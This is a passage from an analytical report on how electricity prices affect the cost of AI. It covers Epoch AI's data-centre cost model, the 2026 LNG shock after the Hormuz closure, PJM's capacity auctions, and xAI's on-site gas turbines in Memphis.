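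Price differences between providers are no better as evidence of cost. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that researchers should judge inference by the tokens it produces from a given supply of energy, notes that list prices vary more than tenfold. It warns against treating this as a difference in cost, since quality, speed, caching and subsidies also vary.

The same paper describes a less direct way for energy to affect prices. In simplified form, its formula for a site's output is:

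tokens per second = the smaller of (computing capacity ÷ computation per token) and (power ÷ energy per token) × utilisation

Either chips or power can limit a site's output. The paper collects measurements for models of about 65 billion parameters on H100s, which range from around 3.5 joules per token with ordinary methods to 1.1 with compressed stored results. The comparison is rough because the tests also differed in other ways. At 8.34 cents per kWh, the improvement saves under 6 cents of electricity per million tokens. At a site with spare chips but no spare power, it could also more than triple output, and the extra supply would lower prices much more than the electricity saving would.

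Falling prices also make electricity a larger share of the price customers pay. At Hausfather's 53 Wh per million tokens, the electricity costs 0.44 cents. That is 3% to 4% of the $0.12 per million tokens that OpenRouter's agents paid in November, compared with half a percent of the list price of Hausfather's own tokens. Many of the open models that agents now use are probably smaller than Claude, which would make the true share lower. But when a price war eliminates margins, electricity's share of the price moves closer to its share of the cost.

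Cheap tokens increase total electricity use whether or not anyone profits from them. Paid token use on OpenRouter grew 52-fold from early January to late November, and spending grew 8.4-fold. Spending has since slowed. The elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage by which use grows for each 1% cut in price. It fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). At an elasticity of 1, customers would spend the same amount however far prices fell. Developers would then process more tokens every month, and pay for the power, with no more income.

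### Energy's share by 2030

Several changes could raise energy's share of the cost, most obviously higher electricity prices. TheCUBE Research cites government modelling in which high demand from data centres adds 3.7 cents per kWh to wholesale prices in part of Texas in 2027. If a site paid that full increase on top of Epoch AI's electricity price, energy's share would rise from 7% to 10%. Demand forecasts vary too widely to determine how likely such increases are elsewhere. Stout reports that EPRI's 2026 scenarios for electricity use by American data centres in 2030 range from about 380 to 790 TWh.

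Cheaper chips would also raise energy's share of the bill, and Nvidia could cut its prices a lot. It keeps 70% to 75% of its revenue after paying for the goods it sells. Epoch AI gives the example of a $40,000 GPU that costs Nvidia $10,000. If competition or a slump in demand halved the price, Nvidia would still sell it for twice what it cost. Energy's share would also rise if chips were used for longer or servers were busier.

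Chip trends, by contrast, would reduce energy's share of the bill. Computation per watt has been improving slightly faster than computation per dollar, so the cost of hardware per watt is rising by about 8% a year. Four more years of that would add a third to the cost of computing equipment and bring energy's share down to between 5% and 6%. Higher interest rates or a shorter useful life for the equipment would lower it further. However, Epoch AI's latest model puts the yearly cost per megawatt at $8.5 million, down from $10.8 million in the earlier model it builds on. The newer model describes a larger site with newer servers and updated prices, so the drop does not show that hardware is getting cheaper per watt, but it is a reason not to rely on the trend.

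| Assumptions for 2030 | Energy's share of yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Hardware cost per watt keeps rising, same electricity price | 5–6% |
| No change | 7% |
| Electricity costs twice as much | 13% |
| Electricity costs twice as much, servers half as much | 18% |
| The same, with servers lasting seven years | about 21% |

A share between 5% and 13% seems most likely. The last two rows combine expensive power with cheap chips, which is unusual because a boom in AI tends to raise both prices and a slump would tend to lower both. It could happen if developers ordered too many chips while power plants and lines were still years behind, or if fuel prices rose for reasons unrelated to AI.

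## Two rises in energy prices in 2026: the Hormuz closure and the PJM grid

Electricity makes up about 7% of the yearly cost of a large AI data centre in Epoch AI's model, so even if electricity prices doubled, the cost of AI should change little. Two price rises in 2026 can be used to test that prediction. One came after a war cut the supply of gas to Europe and Asia. The other was on PJM, the largest American grid, where power became much more expensive as demand from data centres grew faster than supply.

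### The closure of the strait

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, mostly stopped. About a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG) normally passes through the strait. By early April, gas cost about 70% more in Europe and Asia, according to Epoch AI. American prices held steady because the country produces more gas than it uses and its export terminals were already full, so foreign buyers could not import more of it.

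Gas prices affect electricity prices even where most power comes from other sources. In many markets, the most expensive plant needed in a given hour sets the price for every seller, and that plant often burns gas. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea get 30% to 40% of their electricity from gas, while mainland China gets 3%.

Epoch AI forecast in April that the war would probably not seriously disrupt the building of AI computing capacity, even if the strait stayed closed for many more months. It rated the risk as low for Asian chip factories and American data centres, and medium for data centres in Europe and the rest of Asia.

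Others were more worried. In *Asia's AI playbook gets a reality check* (Ang, 2026), Wei Lu, a computer scientist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, argued that the AI boom assumed abundant energy and that the war was "repricing that bet". Bo An, also at Nanyang, expected that higher costs for Asian chipmakers and data centres would spread to technology companies elsewhere.

### Energy in chip making

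The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. It used 25,000 GWh of electricity in 2024, around 8% of Taiwan's total. Epoch AI estimates that this electricity cost roughly $3 billion, or under 3% of TSMC's revenue, at the average industrial price of about 11 US cents per kWh.

The effect on the price of a finished chip is smaller still. Nvidia pays its suppliers $10,000 for a GPU that it sells for $40,000. If electricity accounts for 3% of that $10,000, or $300, a 70% rise in the price of power would add $210. That is about half a percent of what the customer pays, and Nvidia could easily absorb it. Epoch AI thinks that power would have to become well over ten times as expensive to threaten production.

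A physical shortage would be more dangerous than a high price, because TSMC cannot make chips during a power cut. Taiwan and South Korea could ration electricity in a severe crisis, but Epoch AI expects them to cut off other businesses before chip factories. Taiwan's government said that a major LNG producer had assured it of supplies.

The factories also need helium to cool silicon wafers and surround them with an unreactive gas. The Gulf supplies about a third of the world's helium, mostly from Qatar. Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom* reports that Iranian attacks on Qatar's Ras Laffan complex left a major supplier unable to fulfil its contracts, and that production could not restart immediately even if the strait reopened. The credit-rating agency Moody's said chipmakers could draw on stored and recycled helium, but only temporarily. Epoch AI expected chipmakers to outbid other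 users, since helium is worth far more to them than to most other buyers.

South Korea's chip exports reached a record $32.8 billion in March, up more than 150% on a year earlier. The war was only a month old and factories were presumably still using stocks bought before it, so the record is weaker evidence of resilience than it looks. Prices of some chip components had risen 17-fold in a year, which BlackRock, an investment company, attributed to soaring demand rather than disrupted supply.

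### Data centres in Europe, Asia and the Gulf

Expensive power threatens planned data centres more than finished ones, and smaller cloud companies with weak finances are especially vulnerable. But a 70% rise in the price of electricity adds only 5% to a site's total cost, and Epoch AI expects some cancellations at an increase of 10% to 20%.

Even cancelling a site might not reduce the world's computing capacity by much, because the developer could build in the United States instead, or Nvidia could cut its prices to keep the customer.

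The war also affected AI in ways unrelated to power bills. Iran struck Oracle and AWS data centres in the Gulf and disrupted AWS's services. It also threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a site being built for OpenAI with a planned capacity of over a gigawatt. Epoch AI doubts that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about 10% of the world's AI data centres, and thinks the loss of Gulf investment could matter more. That investment is tens of billions of dollars a year, compared with total AI capital spending that may soon exceed $1 trillion.

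### Gas prices by December

The price rise grew much larger after April. LNG traffic through the strait fell by 92% between late 2025 and mid-2026, and stopped in late August (Sassi 2026, *Why LNG is Falling Harder Than Oil in Hormuz*). By October, Qatar's shipments had recovered to only a fifth to a third of their pre-war level (Kennedy 2026, *TTF forensics*).

The price of European gas reached €103.94 per megawatt-hour on 30 October, its highest since December 2022. It fell by almost a fifth within three trading sessions as traders reacted to hints of peace, then recovered to €96 by 23 November, according to The News International's *European natural gas prices surge 8.6%* (2026). Euronews' *European natural gas prices soar* (2026) reports that prices had tripled during the year and that European gas stores were at a record low.

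Asian buyers faced similar prices. The Express Tribune's *High prices choke LNG demand* (2026) reports that China, India and Pakistan cut their use of LNG as its price reached $30 per million British thermal units (MMBtu), or 293 kWh. In October, the Asian price was the highest in almost four years, according to Maritime Logistics Professional's *Asian Imports of LNG to Increase Despite Rising Costs* (2026). By early December, prices in both regions had fallen but were still more than double their pre-war level. The head of Asian LNG trading at Vitol, an energy trading company, expects buyers to keep paying extra for the risk of another disruption, according to gCaptain's *Iran War to Create Lasting Risk Premium for LNG Flow, Vitol Says* (2026).

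American gas averaged $2.93 per MMBtu from June to August, 6% less than a year earlier, even though exceptional heat increased the use of air conditioning (Enerdata's *US Henry Hub gas prices declined by 6% despite record summer heat*, 2026). The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) expects a price of $2.87 this winter (Marcellus Drilling News' *EIA Nov. STEO Cuts 2027 Henry Hub Price to $2.88*, 2026). That is about a tenth of the European price for the same amount of energy.

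The EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) puts American LNG exports at 18 billion cubic feet a day in 2026, up from 15 billion in 2025. Exporters must therefore have gained capacity, so full export terminals cannot be the whole reason American gas prices did not rise. American producers evidently also increased their output enough to supply the extra exports.

### What tripled gas prices could do to a European data centre

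The effect on electricity prices depends on how often gas plants set them. If a plant turns half of the energy in its gas into electricity, the fuel for one kWh of electricity costs 6.4 euro cents when gas is €32 per megawatt-hour. At the November price of €96, three times as high, the fuel costs 19.2 cents, an increase of nearly 13 cents.

A site like the one in Epoch AI's cost model needs 7,090 GWh a year. If it paid the whole increase in every hour, its bill would rise by about €900 million, more than a tenth of the site's total cost of $8.5 billion. That increase would reach the range in which Epoch AI expects some planned projects to fail.

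Most sites would pay less than this because wind, solar or nuclear plants set the price in some hours, and many companies buy power under long fixed-price contracts. Developers also care more about the price over the next 10 or 15 years than the price this winter. Still, the risk to planned European sites was clearly greater by November than it had appeared from the 70% rise in April.

It is unclear how many projects the closure has stopped. A withdrawn application may not mean a cancelled project, because a company that gives up a site in Europe could build elsewhere. Companies still made new commitments during the war. Ang reports that Microsoft promised to invest $5.5 billion in Singapore about a month after the war began.

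### GPU rents and token prices

H100 rents rose by about 95 cents an hour between early 2026 and late November, far more than the recorded rise in electricity prices can explain. Electricity would have had to rise by 68 cents per kWh to account for the increase, but American industrial customers paid less than half a cent more per kWh in the year to May.

Token prices fell steeply over the same period. Changes as large as these could hide a small effect of energy costs. A European operator paying 13 euro cents more per kWh would need to charge another 18 euro cents an hour for each H100, or 6% to 7% of the November rent. Many customers could rent the same chip in the United States, so the operator would probably have to accept a lower profit unless its customers had to keep their data in Europe.

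Companies that sell cheap tokens have less room to absorb the cost. At Hausfather's 53 Wh per million tokens, the same increase in the price of power adds 0.7 euro cents per million tokens. That would be trivial for a model priced at several dollars per million tokens, but it is about 5% of the average price on OpenRouter in November. A winter of high power prices could therefore seriously hurt a European company that sells access to open models on thin margins.

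### How PJM buys capacity

The second price rise happened in the United States, where gas stayed cheap. PJM runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia, an area that includes the data centres of northern Virginia. Besides an energy market, it runs a capacity market, which pays power plants to be available in a future year. Some plants run only a few hours a year, when demand is highest, and could not stay open on energy sales alone.

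PJM forecasts the highest demand in the year it is buying for and adds a reserve. Owners then offer their plants' capacity at a price per megawatt per day. A plant counts for less than its maximum output if it is likely to fail or produce little when the grid is under most strain. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough capacity, and it pays the owners of all accepted plants the price at which supply meets demand.

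A small increase in demand can therefore greatly increase the total cost. Suppose owners offer 100 gigawatts at $30 per megawatt a day and will supply more only at $300. If PJM needs 100 gigawatts, it pays $3 million a day. If it needs 101, it pays $300 for every megawatt, and the daily cost rises to $30.3 million. Customers pay about ten times as much for 1% more capacity, and nearly all of the extra money goes to existing plants.

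Prices in the real auctions changed almost as abruptly. The clearing prices in the table come from *An Investigation of PJMs Capacity Market* (2026), by New Jersey's utility regulator. The last column shows how much data centres added to the cost, according to Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor.

| Year starting in June | Price per megawatt per day | Total cost | Added by data centres |
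|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | not estimated |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion |

PJM blamed the jump to $14.7 billion on rising demand, mainly from data centres, and on the closure of old fossil fuel plants, according to *Energy Bills Likely to Tick up Again in 2026*. Pennsylvania's governor pressed for a cap, which held the price down. PJM estimated that the auction for 2026 would have reached $388.57 without it. The American Public Power Association notes that the cap and a matching floor apply to four auctions.

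High prices have so far attracted very few new power plants, although they are meant to encourage construction. In the July 2026 auction, which covers the year from June 2028, PJM bought 525 megawatts of new or upgraded capacity, down from 2,668 megawatts two auctions earlier, according to Power Magazine. This left PJM 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability requirement (PJM, 2026). The New Jersey report attributes the small amount of new capacity to obstacles outside the market that slow construction, uncertainty about how many data centres will be built, and investors' wariness because PJM repeatedly considers new rules.

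### How much of the rise is due to data centres?

Monitoring Analytics calls data centre growth the primary reason for the high capacity prices. It estimates the effect by rerunning each auction without the data centres' demand. By this method, data centres accounted for $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion total over the last four auctions, as Howland reports in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026).

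Most of that money was for data centres that did not yet exist. In the December 2025 auction, $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion came from forecasts of data centres not yet built, according to Utility Dive. These forecasts raised the price by 61%, while existing and committed data centres raised it by 4%, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026). Across three auctions, the monitor attributes $21.3 billion to data centres beyond those already running. The association's headline puts the cost of unbuilt data centres at $47 billion over three years, but that is the entire cost of the three auctions.

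PJM has to rely on forecasts because a power plant takes years to build. The grid will need the capacity customers have paid for if the data centres open on time, but if many never open, customers will have paid billions of dollars because of demand that didn't arrive. Developers often propose the same project to several utilities, which makes the second outcome more likely for at least part of the forecast.

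SemiAnalysis puts more of the blame on PJM. *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reconstructs the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimates that errors in PJM's model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells data about power and data centres, but the monitor's results also show how much depends on PJM's forecasts.

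Both estimates can be right. When supply is barely sufficient, removing the data centres would lower the price sharply, and so would correcting a modelling error that made PJM buy too much. Each calculation removes one cause and leaves the other in place, so adding the results would count some of the same dollars twice.

Capacity is only part of the cost of wholesale power. PJM's total wholesale cost rose from $43.5 billion in 2024 to $67 billion in 2025, according to Utility Dive. The higher capacity price applied for seven months of 2025 and would account for about $7 billion of the increase, or a little under a third. In the first quarter of 2026, wholesale prices were 76% higher than a year earlier, and the market monitor attributes up to a quarter of that rise to data centres.

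Ostrovsky notes that Texas also has many new data centres but relies less on forecasts to set prices, and that prices there rose only in line with the national average. This supports the view that PJM's rules made the problem worse, though it doesn't prove it, because Texas differs from PJM in other ways, including how easily developers can build power plants.

### The Berkeley Lab finding

A 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that states where electricity demand grew tended to have lower average retail prices, which seems to contradict the idea that data centres raise bills. This could be because utilities spread their fixed costs over more sales.

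The finding does not show that growth caused the lower prices, because factories and data centres tend to choose states where power is cheap, which would produce the same pattern. The study appeared in 2025, and PJM's higher capacity prices took effect only in June of that year, so its evidence must come almost entirely from a period when PJM still had enough capacity. New demand may well have lowered bills while power plants were plentiful, then begun to raise bills when plants became scarce.

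### Who pays

Residents' power bills in the PJM region have risen by about 20%, according to Boswall and colleagues. If the $6.3 billion that data centres added to the cost of the latest auction were split equally among the region's 67 million people, each would pay $94 a year. Businesses and data centres will pay part of it, so the direct cost to households should be lower.

Utilities and state regulators have responded with special tariffs for very large customers. These usually require a data centre to sign a long contract and pay for most of the capacity it reserves, even if it doesn't use it all. A developer that reserved 500 megawatts under a tariff with an 80% minimum would pay for at least 400 megawatts, even if it used only 200. The minimum keeps other customers from having to pay for lines built for demand that never arrives, and it discourages developers from reserving power for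 speculative projects.

In March 2026, large technology companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to pay for their own power. The pledge protects households only if utilities and regulators write that promise into contracts and rates.

Neither measure fully solves the problem of the capacity auction. A data centre can pay its full capacity bill and still raise other customers' bills, because its demand pushes up the price they all pay. To prevent this, the company has to bring new supply along with its new demand. According to BTW Media, Monitoring Analytics wants new data centres either to bring their own supply or to buy capacity separately under 15-year contracts.

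PJM has proposed a separate backstop auction to fill the shortfall. The auction's success depends on states protecting their retail customers from having to share the cost, as Howland reports in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (2026).

### What the price rises add to the cost of AI

The same price rises have a much smaller effect on a company that runs AI models. The table shows their effect on Epoch AI's one-gigawatt site, assuming for the capacity charge that the site draws a full gigawatt when the grid is busiest.

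| Price rise | Extra cost per kWh | Increase in the site's total cost |
|---|---|---|
| PJM capacity, from $28.92 to $325 | 1.5 cents | 1.3% |
| PJM wholesale prices up 76%, applied to the whole electricity price | 6.3 cents | 5% |
| Data centres' part of that rise, at most a quarter | 1.6 cents | 1.3% |
| European gas prices tripled, paid in full in every hour | about 13 euro cents | over 10% |

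The first two rows probably overlap, since the cost of wholesale power includes capacity. The second row also overstates the effect, because part of a customer's bill is for delivery, which does not rise with the wholesale price.

Even if an operator passed on the whole 5%, a $20 monthly subscription would rise by no more than a dollar. The increase would probably be much smaller, because the price also covers research, staff and profit. If companies kept the March pledge by building their own gas plants, the Rabobank prices cited earlier would add only 1% to 2% to the site's total cost.

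Electricity is such a small part of AI companies' costs that they have little reason to use less when its price rises. A capacity price 11 times as high adds about 1% to the cost of running a data centre, which is unlikely to change a company's plans, whereas a household whose bill rises 20% may well cut back. Higher prices will therefore do little to slow the growth of data centres. If PJM cannot get enough new power plants built, it will have to decide which data centres can connect and when, or require some to use less power when supplies run short.

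## Power sooner at a higher price: xAI's data centre in Memphis

A developer that cannot wait for a grid connection can build its own power plant. xAI did this in Memphis for Colossus, the data centre where it trained Grok 4. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) reports that Colossus could draw only eight megawatts from the grid when it opened in 2024. At around 1,700 watts per GPU, that would have run fewer than 5,000 of the site's 100,000 GPUs. xAI installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines to supply the rest.

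Ostrovsky reports that xAI brought 140 megawatts of computing online in 122 days. It could not have bought new turbines that quickly, so it rented turbines instead. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) describes 16-megawatt turbines that fit on ordinary lorries and take weeks to set up. xAI also used 34 truck-mounted gas engines. Each month of waiting would have cost about $135 million, based on the hardware cost of $4.5 million a day estimated earlier for 100,000 GPUs.

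Running a data centre on turbines proved harder than xAI expected. Thousands of GPUs start and stop calculations together, so the site's power draw jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) explains that such swings twist the turbines' shafts and wear them out. A large grid has enough heavy spinning machinery to absorb the swings, but xAI had to add 150 megawatts of batteries.

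### Pollution and permits

Gas turbines emit nitrogen dioxide, which can worsen respiratory diseases. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 analysis by University of Tennessee researchers, who found that nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply in nearby neighbourhoods after xAI installed the turbines. The timing suggests that the turbines caused the rise, but it doesn't rule out traffic or other industry.

The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* reported that the county health department first said temporary turbines needed no permit. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* notes that this contradicted long-standing federal policy. According to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025), xAI had installed 35 turbines without permits. In July 2025 the county approved 15 permanent turbines as backup, with equipment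 to remove most of the nitrogen oxides. Belanger's *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* (2025) reports that images showed 24 turbines on the site at the time. The permit expires on 2 January 2027.

xAI put the computers for its second Memphis site, Colossus 2, in Tennessee and the power plant just across the border in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi allowed temporary turbines to run for up to 12 months without an air permit. In March 2026 it approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines and 1.2 gigawatts of capacity.

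The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April. It says that in 2025 xAI installed 27 turbines without permits, that their capacity is at least 495 megawatts, and that they could emit 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. If they ran at full output all year, that would be about 0.36 grams per kWh, more than three times the rate Holbrook and colleagues use to illustrate a plant with pollution controls. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case on 30 October, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). The judge accepted that Mississippi's regulator had told xAI the turbines were exempt, but ruled that the court did not have to agree.

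The possible fines are smaller than the cost of waiting for power. The NAACP seeks up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each turbine as one violation, the maximum would be $3.4 million a day. Under Epoch AI's cost model, leaving idle the equipment that 495 megawatts can supply would waste about $9 million a day. An order to install pollution controls or stop the turbines would therefore matter more to xAI than a fine.

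Both sites now have grid power. The turbines at the first now serve as backup, and Colossus 2 was drawing power from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the regional supplier, by 1 December 2026, according to Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026). Musk says the link will add almost a gigawatt, but Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) reports that TVA has not confirmed a figure and that the agency's last documented approval was for more than 100 megawatts. xAI is now part of SpaceX, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic among the other companies using the site.

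### Why a connection takes years

Before connecting a large customer, the grid operator simulates power flows at peak demand to see whether any line or transformer would overload. It then quotes the customer a price for the necessary upgrades. If the customer accepts, the operator plans the physical connection and gives a second quote. The utility starts building only after both sides sign an agreement.

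New power plants go through a similar process. Works in Progress reports that their median wait rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. Data centres can now wait up to seven years, according to Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid*.

Joining the queue costs little, and operators generally take requests in order. This encourages the duplicate requests described earlier, and developers also apply before they have customers. In mid-2024 the utility AEP Ohio had requests for 35 gigawatts, 68% of them from developers who did not control any land for the project. Requests to connect data centres to the main Texas grid reached 143.5 gigawatts in October 2025, compared with the grid's record demand of 85.9 gigawatts from all customers.

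Applicants have withdrawn 72% of the requests to connect to American grids made since 2000. A withdrawal can force the operator to repeat its studies of later projects, because those studies assumed upgrades that nobody will now build. In one extreme case, a new study raised a wind farm's upgrade bill from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had started operating. Long waits and unpredictable costs encourage developers to file more speculative requests.

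Operators have responded by raising deposits and studying projects in groups. Works in Progress proposes auctioning places in a faster queue, so developers with serious projects could pay to go first. AI companies would probably win many of those auctions because delays cost them so much.

Even a place at the front of the queue doesn't guarantee prompt delivery. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) reports that utilities that promise 500 megawatts for 2027 may later postpone it to 2029, often without paying a penalty. Gas turbines and the transformers that connect power plants to the grid take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months in the past. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* puts the wait for transformers at four to five years. Holbrook and colleagues report that the first free manufacturing slots for large turbines are now after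 2030.

### What a month is worth

Epoch AI's one-gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year, and $7.9 billion of that continues even if the site has no power. If finished equipment stands idle for a month, the owner wastes $0.66 billion, more than the $0.59 billion that a year of grid electricity costs. The highest extra price worth paying for earlier power is:

premium in cents per kWh = 9.3 × months gained ÷ years of paying the premium

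| Time gained | Premium paid for 2 years | For 5 years | For 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4.6 cents | 1.9 cents | 0.6 cents |
| 6 months | 28 cents | 11 cents | 3.7 cents |
| 2 years | 112 cents | 45 cents | 15 cents |

These figures leave out interest. By Rabobank's estimates, on-site gas power costs 1.5 to 2.1 cents more than grid power, so getting power one month sooner would pay for four to six years of the difference.

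An owner with eager customers loses revenue on top of the cost of idle equipment. Pandey and colleagues estimate that an AI cloud company earns $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt, or up to $1 billion a month. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt of inference can bring in $100 billion a year, enough to pay for a power plant in 20 days, if the whole gigawatt serves paying customers. Anthropic earned about $10 billion a year when it had more than a gigawatt of capacity, including capacity used for training, though AI revenue has grown quickly since.

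The case for paying extra is much weaker if the chips have not arrived. An empty building costs about $0.13 billion a month, so every premium in the table falls by four fifths. A developer who knows the connection date well in advance can also schedule the chips to arrive then and lose very little. The risk is that the utility changes the date after the developer has ordered the chips.

Weak demand also reduces the benefit of getting power sooner. If half the chips have no customers, earlier power is worth roughly half as much, but the owner still has to pay for the power plant. A long contract for on-site power is therefore riskier than a short rental like xAI's.

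### What on-site gas costs

When a power plant fails, a grid can draw on spare capacity from many others, but a data centre without a grid connection needs its own spares. The IEA calculates that on-site gas capacity has to exceed the data centre's demand by 30% to 70%. Epoch AI's site draws up to 1.14 gigawatts, so it would need 1.5 to 1.9 gigawatts of generators. Gas engines and turbines derived from jet engines cost $1,700 to $2,000 per kilowatt, according to Pandey and colleagues, so the generators would cost $2.5 billion to $3.9 billion. Holbrook and colleagues put the typical cost of a complete plant at about $5 billion.

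A $5 billion plant adds 9.2 cents to each kWh if its cost is spread over its life in the same way as the building's. Fuel at last summer's American price adds 2.6 cents if the generators turn 38% of the gas's energy into electricity. The total is almost 12 cents before maintenance. That is more than Rabobank estimated and about 3.5 cents above the grid price in Epoch AI's model, a difference that would raise the site's total cost by 3%.

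A plant that serves only as a bridge can be worth building even at a high cost per kWh. If the owner used it for two years and then scrapped it, its power would cost about 40 cents per kWh before fuel. Leaving the data centre's equipment idle over the same period would cost $1.12 for each kWh it would have used. The owner would also rarely have to scrap the plant, because the generators can provide backup, be moved to another site or be sold. One buyer recently paid 16% over the original price for someone else's place in a turbine maker's queue.

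Some AI companies have reduced the cost by accepting more interruptions. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that many of Meta's AI data centres aim for power 99% of the time and have no backup generators. Losing power for the other 1%, or 88 hours a year, would waste about $80 million of equipment time at a one-gigawatt site. Backup generators, at roughly $1 million per megawatt, would cost around $150 million a year. Skipping them is cheaper, as long as customers can tolerate the outages and training runs can restart without losing much work.

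Permits and pipelines can be bigger obstacles than money. Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico planned two gas plants, each with emissions just below 250 tons a year, the level that triggers a full federal review. The state regulator found that limits so close to the threshold were not enforceable in practice. After more than 7,000 public comments, the developer withdrew the applications and switched to fuel cells, which generate electricity from gas without burning it. The state's supreme court then halted the new permit process, and the pipeline did not open in August 2026 as scheduled. Holbrook and colleagues do not expect gas to arrive before April 2027.

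The IEA also doubts that on-site generation is always quicker, because turbines are scarce. It expects on-site gas to supply data centres with about 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States.

### Solar power, batteries and flexible demand

Solar panels and batteries need no pipeline and emit nothing on site. Cipher's *Here are four fast solutions in the current 'race' for power* quotes Jigar Shah, a former US energy official, who considers solar panels and batteries the only way to meet America's growing demand. The developer Crusoe and the battery company Redwood Materials have run a small data centre in Nevada on 12 megawatts of panels and 63 megawatt-hours of used car batteries since June 2025. The site had power 99.2% of the time over seven months, with the grid as backup.

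A large site would need far more storage. Epoch AI's site draws an average of 809 megawatts, so running it for 16 hours without sun would take about 13,000 megawatt-hours of batteries, 200 times as much as in Nevada. Works in Progress cites a price of $1,300 per kilowatt for batteries that last four hours. At that price, the batteries would cost $4.2 billion, almost as much as a complete gas plant. That doesn't include solar panels or preparations for several cloudy days in a row.

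Most developers have chosen gas. *How AI is powered* (2026), by the campaign group Better Data Center Project, counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas plants for data centres' own use. It estimates that renewables will provide less than a fifth of the energy from current on-site proposals by 2032. Batteries are more common as part of a gas plant, where they smooth out swings in demand.

A cheaper option is to use less grid power when everyone else needs it most. Grids have to be large enough for a few hours of extreme demand, so they have spare capacity the rest of the time. A Duke University study, summarised in the Council on Foreign Relations' *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out*, argues that the existing system could power many more data centres. It estimates that American grids could take 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new customers stopped drawing power for the equivalent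 of about 22 hours a year.

For a one-gigawatt site, leaving the equipment idle for 22 hours a year would waste about $20 million. Starting one month earlier would make up for 33 years of such interruptions. Each interruption would last only a few hours, so a site could also keep working on batteries. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030.

Few data centres offer flexible demand, which seems odd if it is so cheap. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* attributes this to the lack of any framework that rewards large customers for cutting demand when power is scarce. Grid operators also have to trust that the cuts will happen, and a site with spare power for most of the year may still lack a line to carry it. In July 2026, Texas introduced rules that let a data centre connect at full size if the grid operator can reduce its demand when lines are overloaded. These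 rules apply to specific sites, so they should provide a better test than the national estimate.

### Is power the limit on AI?

Many industry leaders say that a shortage of power is limiting AI. Works in Progress quotes Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, predicting that power will limit every future data centre. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would train its models on larger clusters if it had enough energy, and Altman told Congress that energy supply would limit the supply of AI. *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, argues that China is short of chips while the United States is short of power.

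Epoch AI challenged this view in December 2025 in a newsletter titled *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* The main argument, as Ostrovsky later put it, is that energy costs little compared with hardware, so companies that can pay for the chips can probably pay for power too. Buyers can choose less efficient generators, rent equipment or pay to jump a queue, and their total costs rise by only a few per cent.

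Orders in 2026 support Epoch AI's argument. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 gigawatts of binding orders for on-site power equipment for AI, about 20 of them placed in the second quarter. When the large turbine makers sold out, buyers turned to companies that make truck and ship engines. The number of manufacturers with large orders rose from 12 to 22 in a year. OpenAI's site in Shackelford County, Texas, will run on more than 500 gas engines.

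Far less of this equipment is running. Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site plants to power only about 3 gigawatts of American computing equipment by the end of 2026, while Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that the country will add 21 gigawatts of data centres this year. The grid still supplies most new sites. Some of the orders may never lead to a working plant. Buyers have begun to resell turbines from failed projects, and the IEA found in April that only about a fifth of on-site gas projects had begun clearing land or building. But half of the ordered capacity, if it were running by 2030, would still exceed the top of the IEA's range. The order and construction estimates both come from SemiAnalysis, which has a commercial interest in the market.

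The evidence on delays is less clear. NYU DRI says that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation, and blames a shortage of electrical equipment. SemiAnalysis considers such reports overblown. The two also disagree on how much capacity companies planned to open in 2026, so estimates of the share that is late are unreliable.

As well as the power shortage, the IEA reports a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need, which it expects to last until at least the end of 2027. High GPU rents don't show which shortage matters more, because the rent covers both the chip and the power to run it.

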